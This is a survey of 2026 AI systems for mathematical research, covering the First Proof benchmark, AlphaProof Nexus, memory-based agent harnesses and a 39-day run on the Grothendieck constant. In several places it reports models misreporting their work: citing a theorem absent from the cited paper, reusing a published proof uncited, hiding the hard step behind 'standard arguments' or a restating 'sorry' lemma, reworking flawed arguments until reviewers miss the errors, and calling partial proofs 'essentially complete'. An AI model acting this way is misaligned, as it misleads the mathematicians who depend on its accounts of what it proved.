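Comparing such systems is difficult because once someone publishes the solution to a research problem, any system with web access can find it. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians tried to get around this with First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research that they had solved but not yet put online. Each had a proof of at most five pages, and most were lemmas for longer papers. The mathematicians explain in *First Proof* (2026) that they were testing only the last and best-defined stage of research, after somebody has found the question and the framework for answering it.

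The organisers released the questions on 5 February and the solutions just over a week later. Anyone could take part, and nobody graded the answers formally. In the organisers' own trials, the publicly available model GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved problems 9 and 10.

Google DeepMind ran Aletheia twice, with a different underlying model each time, and pasted in the questions unchanged. Both runs proposed solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. Feng and colleagues report that the better of the two answers to each of the six problems was correct, according to a majority of the experts they consulted. The experts disagreed only about problem 8, where five of the seven accepted the proof. One run solved four problems and the other five, counting the disputed proof.

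OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports attempts at all ten problems by a model still in training. OpenAI considers five of the attempts (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) likely to be correct. It had also been confident about problem 2, but withdrew that claim after the official commentary appeared. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry an earlier strategy that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts. If the experts are right about all these proofs, the two companies together solved eight of the ten problems.

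According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the submissions nearly impossible to check and in some cases could not tell how much of the work people had done.

### First Proof, second round

For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with human proofs of up to eight pages. Each system received all ten at once and had 24 hours to answer without further human input. Thirty specialists then refereed the anonymous solutions, with two or three on each. The editors passed solutions they judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions, and failed those that needed major revisions or had no clearly salvageable approach.

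| System | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil produced nothing for problem 6 because of server errors at OpenAI, but the organisers think it would probably have passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gives the best score as "six or seven". Timeouts disrupted Momus's run.

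ProofCouncil and the UCLA system are harnesses that call ChatGPT 5.5 Pro many times, whereas OpenAI's entry used one prompt per problem. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as the single prompts and produced passing proofs for the same five problems. ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much and passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone did not. One of these, problem 5, was to determine whether a certain randomly disturbed heat equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The problem's three contributors had needed four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil proved that the equation cannot, at a cost of $313. Its proof took a different route and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

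The meaning of a pass depends on the problem. ProofCouncil's other extra pass was on problem 3, which asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. Nobody knows the full answer. The contributors had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a well-known conjecture. ProofCouncil did not find this connection, but it proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a further family of values that appears to be new. The referees asked only for minor revisions, so a pass on this problem means correct and original work on part of the question.

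Referees often found proofs that worked out routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest step with a phrase such as "standard arguments". On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, but that paper contains no such theorem. On problem 2, three systems passed by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them didn't cite him, although they reused even his labels. The harnesses had tried to check their citations.

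Scores rose again in the autumn. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results of a third batch of ten problems, which the organisers published in October under similar rules. ProofCouncil solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven.

### AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) presents AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that uses Lean instead of a model to verify proofs.

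The system starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean accepts "sorry" as a temporary placeholder for any missing proof. In the basic version, several subagents work on the file separately, in bounded stretches called episodes. Within an episode, the model edits its proof, Lean checks the result after each turn, and any error message guides the next edit. If gaps remain at the end, the subagent adds a comment on what it learned, and its next episode begins from the annotated file.

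The full version adds AlphaProof, the specialised prover that had worked on the Kakeya construction, to try to fill individual gaps. It also adds an evolutionary store of unfinished proofs that all the subagents share. Because Lean only accepts or rejects proofs, a cheaper model compares the unfinished ones with one another and ranks them by how promising they look.

Erdős problem 125 shows how the model and AlphaProof work together. The problem concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only 0s and 1s in base 3 and the other with only 0s and 1s in base 4. The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N is. In one attempt, the model conjectured that they don't and outlined a proof. AlphaProof filled every gap except the central one. The model identified this step as too large, split it into smaller lemmas and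 edited them several times, after which AlphaProof proved them all.

The full version solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems that had Lean statements, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computation, but that figure excludes the 344 problems the system did not solve, each of which could use up to 3,000 episodes. Costs for the later prover *h1* (2026) are reported in the same way, so these figures show little about the total cost of searching for proofs, which includes failed attempts.

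Problems could still be misstated in Lean. The system first proved a version of problem 125 that used a different notion of density from the one intended, and people had to correct the statement before the system solved the intended problem. The model could also still avoid the hard part of a proof. In many failed attempts, it moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and marked the lemma "sorry". Explicit instructions not to do this had no effect. First Proof's referees had to find the same fault by reading, but in Lean the "sorry" shows that the proof is unfinished.

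### What one attempt leaves for the next

The Erdős sweeps are 700 short projects rather than one long one, because each problem was attempted separately. They add parallel computation without lengthening the chain of dependent steps. Aletheia's two runs on First Proof show the drawback of separate attempts, since neither run could use the other's work. One run solved problem 5 but made a critical error on problem 7, while the other solved problem 7 but misread problem 5. At OpenAI, people carried information between attempts by telling the model which earlier strategies to retry.

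Partial progress is also lost when a run ends. On First Proof's problem 4, which no system solved, ProofCouncil made some progress beyond the existing literature, reduced the rest to an inequality, and clearly labeled its proof incomplete. The referees doubted that the inequality was any easier than the original question. A mathematician might have tested the inequality the next day, but ProofCouncil's run was over. AlphaProof Nexus does better because a subagent's comment carries over into its next episode. In the basic version, though, the subagents share nothing with each other, so a hundred of them can try the same failed approach.

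Several systems from 2026 keep what remains of failed proofs, which is harder than it sounds. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) traces three runs, totalling 186 hours, on an open question about how much of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the message is lost. Three models from different companies had to approve any claimed solution. They checked twelve attempts and none passed, but in ten cases one verifier returned an error or an unreadable reply, which the harness recorded as a rejection, so those attempts would have failed even if they were perfect. In three cases Gemini approved a solution that GPT rejected. A system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced all three as solutions, although the question is still open.

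The harness also saved lemmas for later attempts, and 24 of the 93 came from reviews of rejected proofs. One was a reviewer's correction of a calculation, saying that a certain value is 4/9, not 5/8. Without the faulty proof beside it, the correction looks like an established fact about the problem. Later attempts retrieved such lemmas, but Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the lemmas caused harm.

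A sufficiently strong model in a simple loop may not need a better memory. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus on the nine Erdős problems they had already solved, and it solved all nine. It cost less than the full version on most of them, but two to five times as much on the hardest. Smaller models in the same loop solved none. The team had chosen the full version's more elaborate design when simple loops did poorly on competition problems, and they expect its remaining advantage to shrink as models improve. The UCLA harness's results in First Proof also suggest that a simple loop may be enough for a strong model.

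But the full version had already solved all nine problems, so they can't show whether shared records would help on the 344 it failed to solve. First Proof's organisers likewise chose questions with known proofs of at most eight pages. These results are good evidence that a strong model in a simple loop can finish a short proof that is within its ability. They don't show how the same loop would perform on a question that takes weeks of failed attempts just to find the right lemma.

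## Agents with written memory, March to September 2026

Aletheia and similar systems lose most of what they learn when a run ends. From March 2026, several groups described agents that keep written records and read from them before each new step. The records range from one text file to a graph of thousands of checked statements.

### Thirty-one explorations

*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes how a model with a single log file solved half of a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. The problem concerns m³ points, each labelled with three coordinates from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way arrows leave every point, and each raises a different coordinate by 1, with m − 1 going back to 0. The goal is to divide the arrows into three sets so that each set forms a single closed route through all m³ points, for every m greater than 2.

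Knuth had a solution for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m from 4 to 16. Stappers then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6. He instructed it to update a file called plan.md after every program it ran, before starting the next one. It numbered its attempts:

- Explorations 1 and 2 tried simple formulas, which failed, and a brute-force search, which was too slow.
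- Exploration 15 sorted the points into layers according to the remainder when m divides the sum of the coordinates. Every arrow leads from one layer to the next.
- Exploration 20 found a solution for a small case by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate in order to escape a dead end.
- After exploration 25, Claude wrote that annealing "can find solutions but cannot give a general construction".
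- Exploration 27 produced three routes that each worked for m from 3 to 9 but clashed at a few points. Exploration 29 showed that many ways of removing the clashes were impossible.
- Exploration 30 went back to the solution from exploration 20 and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate.
- Exploration 31 turned this observation into a program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

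This took about an hour. Stappers tested the program for every odd m up to 101, Knuth proved that it always works for odd m, and Kim Morrison formalised Knuth's proof in Lean.

Much like the closed loop in the chessboard example, the solution that exploration 30 needed was a by-product of annealing, which Claude had already dismissed. A log that recorded only Claude's verdict on annealing would have left that solution out. But Claude didn't keep the log reliably. Stappers had to remind it to update the log after every two or three programs, and some earlier search results were lost when random errors forced him to restart Claude.

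Stappers asked Claude to continue with even values of m. It had already found solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but saw no way to generalise them. It got stuck and eventually could no longer "write and run explore programs correctly", so he stopped it. Knuth gives no cause, but one possible explanation is a context window crowded with old programs. In a later attempt of about four hours, Claude made some progress but spent most of the last part speeding up its search instead of looking for a general construction.

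Other people settled the even case within days. Ho Boon Suan used GPT-5.3-Codex to find a construction for even m ≥ 8, and GPT-5.4 Pro then wrote a 14-page proof that he didn't need to edit. Keston Aquino-Michaels found a much simpler construction by having GPT and Claude work together and share data. Solving the whole problem therefore took several people and several models, although the hour that made it famous involved one person and one model.

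### Workstreams that reviewers can block

In the AI co-mathematician, the Google DeepMind system that Bérczi and Lackenby used, the harness keeps the records. Zheng and colleagues describe a hierarchy of agents. A user first agrees on the question and goals with a project coordinator, which then starts workstreams that can run in parallel. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which calls subagents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. All the agents write to a shared file system, so one workstream can use code or results from another.

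Each workstream has to produce a report with margin notes that show where its claims come from. Several reviewing agents check the report and stay on between rounds, so they can see whether a revision answers their objections. The workstream is complete only when all of them approve. If it can't satisfy them, the system marks it unfinished and warns the user. The system keeps failed workstreams permanently, so that the user and the agents can draw on them when planning new ones.

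Reviews can change a project's direction, as they did with Lackenby's question. A presentation describes a group by generators and by relations, which are equations between them. Lackenby asked whether every finite group has a finite presentation in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite. One workstream found two presentations without this property, noted that they didn't settle the question, and decided to stop with a sharper conjecture. A reviewing agent then saw a method that might prove the answer is yes, and the workstream switched to it. This produced the flawed proof that Lackenby repaired. He then generalised the result and added examples, and a final review by the system found two minor errors.

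The other users also prepared a good deal. Bérczi wrote an introduction to his conjectures, including a hint from his earlier experiments with AlphaEvolve. The system produced proofs of two of the conjectures, which people were still checking when Zheng and colleagues published. Semon Rezchikov supplied papers and agreed on an exact statement with the coordinator. The system then proved a lemma that essentially answered his question about Hamiltonian systems, which are equations of motion from mechanics. He also valued a failed attempt, saying that without the system he "could have easily spent a week dreaming" about the approach.

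These are real research questions, but Zheng and colleagues don't say how long the projects lasted, and they report that other users found the system less useful. Their main measurement comes from FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers. The research organisation Epoch AI entered the problems itself, with the 48-hour limit. The system solved 23 of 48 (48 per cent), compared with 19 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on. It solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, but missed two that other systems had solved.

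The score doesn't show how much of the result came from the system's design and how much from computing power. Epoch AI normally caps the amount of text a model may use, but Zheng and colleagues' system had no cap. Most attempts also finished well within the usual limit, so the benchmark barely tests whether records stay useful over weeks.

Zheng and colleagues report that, besides reworking bad arguments until reviewers miss the errors, the system's agents sometimes enter an endless cycle of rejection and revision. Their reasoning becomes less grounded with each round, and experienced users learn to distrust a workstream in this state. Zheng and colleagues also judge that when an unplanned difficulty arises, current models' decisions about what to do next are "far behind human capabilities and expectations". In the terms of Li and colleagues' research cycle, the harness can maintain the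 state and enforce checks, but it can't supply research judgement.

### Choosing what each step reads

In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) see the main problem as choosing which records to read at each step. They argue that long proofs fail more often because the agent loses track of what remains to be proved than because the model can't find a valid next step.

RMA (Research Math Agents), from the Georgia Institute of Technology, keeps a store with separate types of record for versions of the proof, open and resolved issues, plans, literature, definitions, strategic ideas and evaluations. Suppose a proof relies on an unproved Lemma 3, and three later claims rely on Lemma 3. RMA works on the gap in rounds:

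1. A critic searches the current proof for gaps. It records that Lemma 3 lacks a proof, what a repair would need, and whether the main theorem depends on it.
2. The harness ranks the open issues by severity. Among equally severe issues, it puts first the one on which most unresolved claims depend.
3. A solver receives the current proof, the issue, and related records such as earlier attempts to fix it. If these don't fit, the harness drops whole records, starting with the least important, so that it never cuts a lemma off mid-sentence.
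4. The solver returns a local repair. After several repairs, a simulated meeting of mathematicians considers the overall strategy, and another agent revises the proof.
5. An evaluator scores the result, and the next round begins with a fresh search for gaps.

The run ends when no critical issue remains, when two rounds bring no measurable progress, or when it reaches the limit on rounds. If RMA cannot prove the full theorem, it records the strongest partial result it can prove and states what remains open.

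Zhao and colleagues tested the parts by weakening them one at a time, a procedure called ablation. They used 30 research questions from a public collection and capped spending at $100 per question. Three language models scored the proofs from 0 to 10.

| Part of RMA | Weakest version | Intermediate version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory between rounds | none: 2.6 | previous round only: 4.8 | whole store: 8.5 |
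| Text given to each step | everything: 3.4 | everything, cut off to fit: 5.7 | selected records: 8.5 |
| Order of repairs | order of discovery: 5.4 | severity: 7.1 | severity and dependent claims: 8.5 |

A plain loop of critique and revision, with the same model and budget, scored 4.5. RMA without memory scored lower than the loop, so its extra agents were useful only because they could build on earlier work. Giving each step the whole memory scored almost as low as having no memory, although part of that drop came from requests too long for the model to process.

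The scores need some caution because one of the three judges was the model RMA runs on. A separate test with human judges is more convincing. Zhao and colleagues replaced the typed records with summaries and kept the rest of the harness and the budget the same. Mathematicians who didn't know which version had written each proof passed 25 of 30 from the full system and 16 of 30 from the version with summaries. Only the full system passed on 13 questions, and only the version with summaries passed on four. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5 per cent of the time. This supports Anthropic's warning about what summaries lose, though not overwhelmingly.

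RMA also complicates the finding that a strong model needs only a simple loop. In the second round of First Proof, judges passed RMA's answers to eight of ten problems and the plain loop's answers to four, at a cost of $1,850 each. These figures aren't comparable with the organisers' results, because Zhao and colleagues recruited different judges, who passed only three of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers, whereas the organisers' referees had passed five.

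These results do not come from a long project. The 30 questions already had published solutions, which may have been in the model's training data, and the ablation runs lasted at most six rounds. The average score rose from 4.5 after the first round to 8.5 after the sixth, with each gain smaller than the last. The experiment shows that good records help over six rounds, but it did not test whether records stay accurate over a longer run of, say, sixty rounds.

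### Stellar Colosseum

RMA starts from a draft proof and repairs it. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026), released by Google Research in September, is designed to avoid drafting a proof too early. It first explores strategies, each written as a card that states the main idea, the lemmas it needs, the first serious obstacle and a test that could refute it. The model is then called again to criticize each card.

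A "readiness gate" then checks whether a strategy is definite enough to become a proof plan. A difficult lemma may still be unproved, provided its statement and role are clear. Exploration continues if resolving an open question could change the whole approach. For the chessboard problem, "show that every covering needs equal numbers of black and white squares, then count them" would pass, but "search more cleverly for a covering" would fail because it doesn't specify what must be true for the search to succeed.

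After the gate, the harness divides the proof into sections and records how they depend on each other. Independent sections can proceed in parallel. If a reviewer rejects a section, the system retries only that section. A final verifier reads the whole proof, because sections that are correct separately may use a definition differently or drop a condition. One definite fatal error is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approve it. The system then repairs the affected sections or, if the error undermines the strategy, returns to exploration with the failed draft and the objections.

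Within each stage, many calls to the model produce candidates, and others merge them. Lin and colleagues give an example with 128 candidates and 64 merging nodes. Each node reads five different candidates chosen at random, together with the critiques of them, and writes a new one. The nodes make 64 × 5 = 320 selections in total, so on average

320 / 128 = 2.5

nodes read each candidate. The groups overlap, which gives an idea several chances to survive while each node reads only a little.

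Although an average of 2.5 nodes read each candidate, some candidates go unread. Each node has a 123/128 chance of missing a given candidate, so the chance that all 64 miss it is (123/128)⁶⁴, or about 8 per cent. On average, about ten of the 128 candidates drop out unread. Merging can also bury an unusual idea among many variants of a common one, a risk that Lin and colleagues acknowledge. A separate curator reads the strategy cards and critiques and saves useful lemmas, references, observations and failed approaches, so material from a discarded candidate can still reach later rounds.

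Colosseum's main result is a score of 71.0 per cent on TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. It combines two complete runs with different Gemini models, which scored 54.0 and 55.0 per cent. For each problem, one model wrote eight critiques of the first run's proof. If the model judged the proof correct in at least five of them, the system submitted it. Otherwise, it submitted the other run's proof. Choosing between the proofs this way solved 48 more problems than the better run alone.

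A single Colosseum run with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher than that model alone (30.3 per cent), but only two points higher than Gemini 3.1 Deep Think (52.0 per cent). GPT-5.6 Pro scored 68.0 per cent without the harness. An automated grader with access to the published proof marked all the answers. Each task states an already proved theorem, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system can decide what is worth proving or recognise a false conjecture.

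The research cases are closer to real projects. Lin and colleagues list five new results to which Colosseum contributed. One concerns how few rows of a large data table an algorithm must keep to preserve the table's distances to every low-dimensional subspace. Researchers had a sampling rule but didn't know whether a weak bound came from the rule or from their analysis. Colosseum found the first version of a proof that the same rule gives a much better bound. For all five results, Lin and colleagues leave the details of how people and the system divided the work to separate papers, so the list is weak evidence about autonomy.

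Colosseum also returned to Knuth's problem. Aquino-Michaels had checked his simple construction by computer for even m up to 2,000 but had no general proof. Colosseum wrote a 46-page draft proof for this construction and a 75-page one for a second construction. The rules for each route are short, but a proof must deal with many exceptional cases and show that no route splits into smaller loops. These long drafts show that the dependency graph can keep a large argument coherent, though people already had good reason to believe the answer.

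The best evidence of a long chain of exploration comes from a problem about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. After an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about it, Lin and colleagues gave the problem to Colosseum without internet access. Colosseum carried partial results and objections forward through 15 rounds of exploration, reached the main structure of the OpenAI model's argument, and produced a 22-page draft. The researchers already knew that a model could solve the problem, which helps in deciding whether to pay for another round.

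### Danus and other shared stores

The system in *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has run for longer on a single documented problem. The paper describes a main agent that assigns tasks to between three and nine workers. Each worker proves one statement at a time and submits the proof to a verifier, which reads it with a fresh context. If the proof passes, the statement is added to a shared "fact graph" with its proof and links to the facts it uses. The main agent doesn't write proofs. It reviews progress every hour or two, consults GPT-5.5 Pro about strategy, and redirects the workers.

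The longest case took seven workers about five days. The task was to construct, for every matroid (a combinatorial abstraction of linear independence), a counterpart of the tangent class, an object from geometry. The prompt did not suggest an approach. Danus built a graph of 3,157 verified facts, 664 of which support the final theorem. The longest chain in which each fact depends on the one before contains 54 facts, not counting failed attempts.

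GPT-5.5 Pro alone didn't solve the problem, and neither did three runs of Rethlas. Rethlas is an earlier system with the same kind of workers and the same verifier, but it uses a single proof document instead of the graph. Danus used more computing power, which may explain part of the difference.

Danus proved a conjecture about the growth of a number sequence in about 90 minutes with no mathematical guidance. On a problem about foliations, which divide a space into layers, it solved the three classes of cases that the experts considered harder, then stalled on the other two until one of the experts suggested a method.

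A graph of verified facts can still contain errors from outside it. In one project, Danus misread a published theorem's condition "dimension ≥ 3" as "dimension > 3" and couldn't complete the three-dimensional case until a person noticed. In another, it relied on a paper with a faulty definition, and the verifier accepted the result because it treats cited work as correct. After experts found the mistake, Danus withdrew 23 facts and rebuilt the proof. Because the graph records dependencies, Danus can remove a bad fact together with everything built on it. An agent with ordinary notes would have to work out the consequences again.

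Shurui Liu, who worked on Danus, reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that the system's successor, Pharos, drops several components that made up for weaknesses in older models. Liu expects separate roles and a bounded context for each agent to remain useful, because even the strongest models can lose track of which line of work they are pursuing when one context contains several. With GPT-6 Astra, Pharos worked for 20 hours without help and found a new proof of a conjecture of Hartshorne's that had already been proved. The same model had failed without Pharos, even with expert guidance.

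*MechMath Agent Team*, by Cao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), takes a stricter approach to sharing. Each agent can write only in its own directory, and agents exchange files instead of messages, so one agent's unchecked mistake doesn't spread through a common workspace. A central orchestrator keeps a task list that no other agent can edit, which prevents agents from declaring their own work finished. Agents on the same project share a memory of lemmas, ideas, Lean proofs and records of failures, but separate projects share nothing. The researchers and their collaborators solved 11 problems with the system during a two-month trial, though no single run lasted that long.

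Lin and colleagues describe two other systems in which agents share work more openly. In Station, agents choose their own directions and publish an internal literature that later generations of agents can extend. In EinsteinArena, agents that belong to different users exchange and discuss submissions, and shared verifiers check the results. Both systems resemble a research community more than a single project, so knowledge can last longer than any one agent or goal.

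### What to write down about a failure

Failed attempts can easily outnumber results. In a Danus project on curves within foliations, the system recorded 63 verified facts and 239 failed paths.

Colosseum's curator records exactly where an approach failed and what conditions might let a variant work. Such an entry would have been useful for Wiles's abandoned Iwasawa approach. Colosseum also keeps each critique attached to the proposal it concerns, so a later agent is less likely to mistake a correction for an established fact. An agent could make a similar mistake with the lemmas that Xu and colleagues' system saved from rejected proofs.

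When Danus's main agent summarises a stalled line of work, it must say whether the method failed or the failure is evidence against the statement. In the chessboard example, the failed searches alone might only mean that the program is poor, but every search left two white squares uncovered, which is evidence against the statement.

When agents repeat a mistake, such as confusing similar notation from two sources, MechMath stores a general rule against it for later sessions. Cao and colleagues argue that such mistakes recur across problems, whereas a successful derivation usually applies to only one. Such rules are reasonable for bad habits, but a rule against a mathematical approach would be risky because the obstacle to that approach may not be permanent.

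These designs are plausible, but there is little evidence about which kind of failure record helps most. RMA's ablations measured the value of the whole store, not of its failed attempts alone. Partial successes may be just as hard to record honestly. Liu, Gao and colleagues found that a model left to itself will describe an argument with one unproved condition as "essentially complete". Danus therefore forbids progress reports from estimating progress as a number, and lets them call a result proved only if a verified fact establishes it unconditionally. The system had no such rule at first in the Grothendieck run, where proofs of restricted cases counted as progress on a general claim.

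## The Grothendieck constant run, June and July 2026

The run on the Grothendieck constant, a number mathematicians have been trying to determine since the 1950s, lasted 39 days, from 16 June to 24 July 2026. Danus worked on its longest documented problem for about five days. Li and colleagues drew their model of the research cycle from the 39-day run, and their account covers its mistakes as closely as its results.

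### What the constant measures

The problem starts with a table of numbers and assigns a sign, +1 or −1, to each row and each column. Each entry is multiplied by the sign of its row and the sign of its column, and the goal is to choose the signs that make the sum of the results as large as possible. This problem is NP-hard, so probably no method solves it quickly for every large table.

A standard shortcut replaces each sign with a unit vector, an arrow of length 1 pointing in any direction in a space of many dimensions. The product of two signs becomes the inner product of two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Computers can solve this version efficiently. Its best total may be larger than the original one but is never smaller, because a pair of opposite arrows can stand in for the two signs.

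A table with two rows and two columns, with entries 1, 1, 1 and −1, shows the difference. Every choice of signs gives a total of 2 or −2, so the best is 2. With arrows, if the two column arrows are at right angles and the row arrows point along their sum and their difference, each entry contributes 1/√2 and the total is 2√2, or about 2.83. Here the shortcut overshoots by a factor of √2, about 1.41.

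The Grothendieck constant, K, is the worst case of this factor over tables of every size. It also determines how far quantum physics can exceed the classical limits in a certain class of two-player games, as Jones and Malavolta (2026) explain in *The Grothendieck Constant is Strictly Larger than Davie-Reeds' Bound*.

Jean-Louis Krivine proved in 1977 that K is at most π/(2 log(1+√2)), or about 1.7822, and conjectured that this is its exact value. Davie in 1984 and Reeds in 1991 independently proved that K is at least 1.6769. Braverman and three colleagues refuted Krivine's conjecture in 2011, but their improvement was so small that they didn't quantify it.

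The lower bound did not move again until March 2026, when Heilman's *A Lower Bound for Grothendieck's Constant* raised it by about 10⁻²⁶ and Jones and Malavolta raised it by 10⁻¹². In June, two papers independently lowered Krivine's upper bound by about 10⁻⁵. One was Heilman's *An Upper Bound on Grothendieck's Constant*. The other was *The Grothendieck Constant is Less Than π/(2 log(1+√2)) − 10⁻⁵*, by Li, Saha and colleagues, the team that carried out the run.

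*New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the proofs from the run. They show that K lies between 6π/11, about 1.7136, and 1.7819, so its first decimal digit is 7. The upper bound is only 0.00035 below Krivine's. The lower bound rose by almost 0.037, which closed about a third of the gap between the previous bounds.

### How one method gives both bounds

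To prove an upper bound on K, mathematicians look for a way to turn arrows back into signs without losing too much of the total. The simplest way is to cut the space in half at random through its centre and give +1 to the arrows on one side and −1 to those on the other. If two arrows have inner product t, the product of their signs is on average (2/π) arcsin t. When t is 1 the average is also 1, but when t is 0.5 it is only a third. The contributions of different entries in the table therefore shrink by different factors, which can reduce the total too much when some entries are positive and others negative.

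Krivine corrected this by first replacing the arrows with new ones whose inner products are sin(γt), for a fixed number γ. The arcsine then cancels the sine, and the average product of the signs is exactly (2γ/π)t. Every entry shrinks by the same factor, so some choice of signs must keep at least that share of the total, and K is at most π/(2γ). A larger γ gives a better bound. But the construction works only if the coefficients in the series

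sin(γt) = γt − γ³t³/6 + …

add up to at most 1 once their minus signs are dropped. This limits γ to log(1+√2), or about 0.8814, which gives Krivine's bound.

A Krivine scheme generalises the method by replacing the flat cut with other rules for assigning signs. In place of arcsin t there is then some other function

H(t) = b₁t + b₃t³ + b₅t⁵ + …

and the inverse of H takes over the role of the sine. For the flat cut, b₁ = 1 and b₃ = 1/6. Each scheme has its own largest permitted γ, and a search for a better upper bound is a search for a scheme with a larger one.

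Assaf Naor and Oded Regev proved in 2014 that such schemes can approach the exact value of K if they can use ever more dimensions and be mixed by picking one at random. By their theorem, any limit on the upper bounds these schemes can prove is also a lower bound on K. If γ can never exceed Γ, for any mixture in any number of dimensions, then K must be at least π/(2Γ).

### The system

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, did the mathematical reasoning. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus and Claude Fable 5, acted as coding agents, writing and running programs. Each session began by reading a bulletin, a short summary of the whole project, and ended with a report on what it had tried and found. The harness merged the reports into the bulletin, which it rewrote roughly 200 times. Full transcripts and experiments went into an archive far too large for any session to read.

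Over about 240 sessions, the system made 2,091 model calls and used 152 million tokens, or about 73,000 per call. The run cost about $5,400, only slightly more than the UCLA harness spent in a day on First Proof's ten short problems. The researchers operating the system gave it about 40 directives, or one for every six sessions.

They also gave the system a problem statement that suggested directions for both bounds, a family of schemes called cubic–quintic, and software for certifying them. A cubic–quintic scheme bends the flat cut with a cubic polynomial and adjusts how strongly one of its two coordinates depends on t. It describes the limit of ordinary schemes as their dimension grows, and Saha and colleagues used it to answer whether more dimensions can improve the upper bound, which Braverman's group had left open. Because people supplied this framework, the published upper bound is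 weaker evidence of the system's own ability than the lower bound is.

### Six failures with one cause

The system began with the upper bound. It raised γ from 0.8814 to about 0.882 and then got stuck. In sessions 12 to 17 it tried six different mechanisms to get around the obstacle, and all failed for the same reason. A good scheme needs a large b₁ and small later coefficients, so the system tried to cancel b₃, but whatever cancelled b₃ also reduced b₁.

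The system recorded and tagged each of the six failures, then began a seventh variation. The failures had something in common, as the forty failed searches of the chessboard did, and studying it would have been more worthwhile than making another attempt.

In session 18 the operators told the system to stop looking for a way around the obstacle and to combine the failures into a proof that no scheme can do much better. Such a proof would give a lower bound on K through Naor and Regev's theorem. The directive contained no new mathematics, because the problem statement had suggested this route and the system had already gathered the evidence for it. During the same session, the system identified Naor and Regev's theorem as the link it needed and proved a first ingredient in every dimension. It also identified the difficulty, which was that the ceilings it could prove covered too few schemes.

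### Fourteen sessions of partial results

Within days the system had proved an upper bound of about 0.8866 for two-dimensional schemes and had numerical evidence for 0.8846. Proving 0.8866 for all schemes would have given a lower bound of about 1.772 on the Grothendieck constant. But Naor and Regev's theorem requires an upper bound that covers every dimension and every mixture, and the two-dimensional proof did not extend to the general case.

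The system worked on the extension in fourteen sessions between sessions 32 and 51. In each, it reduced the problem to a smaller lemma, proved the lemma in a restricted case, and left the general argument unfinished. The restricted results went into its working memory as progress, which made the project seem to be advancing when the system read those notes in later sessions, although the general claim was no closer to a proof.

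The system did do two useful things in the same period. It checked the constants in Naor and Regev's theorem against the original paper, and it calculated that any general ceiling up to 0.93669 would match or beat the bound of Davie and Reeds. A general result could therefore be much cruder than the two-dimensional one and still be new. That was a good reason to trade precision for generality, but the system did not change course until the operators intervened again.

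In the second major redirection, they told the system to spend several sessions on theory alone, for two reasons. First, better two-dimensional results would not help, because only a ceiling for all schemes gives a lower bound. Second, the project needed a new idea, which more programming would not supply. In session 55, the system mapped how the results of the previous weeks depended on one another and found the recurring mistake of recording restricted results as general progress, and in session 56 it found the idea it needed.

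### Why the new constraint survives averaging

A mixture uses one scheme with some probability and another scheme the rest of the time. Its b₁ and b₃ are each the average of the two schemes' values, weighted by those probabilities. The system's earlier arguments relied on nonlinear combinations of such numbers, which do not average this way.

A constraint can hold for every single scheme and still fail for a mixture of schemes. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy xy ≤ 0, but the point halfway between them, (½, ½), does not, because its product is ¼. Both points also satisfy x + y ≤ 1, and so does every point between them, because the sum for a mixture is a weighted average of the two sums. This second condition is affine, meaning that it contains only fixed multiples of x and y and a constant. If every single scheme satisfies an affine constraint, so does every mixture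 and every limit of mixtures, which Naor and Regev's theorem also requires.

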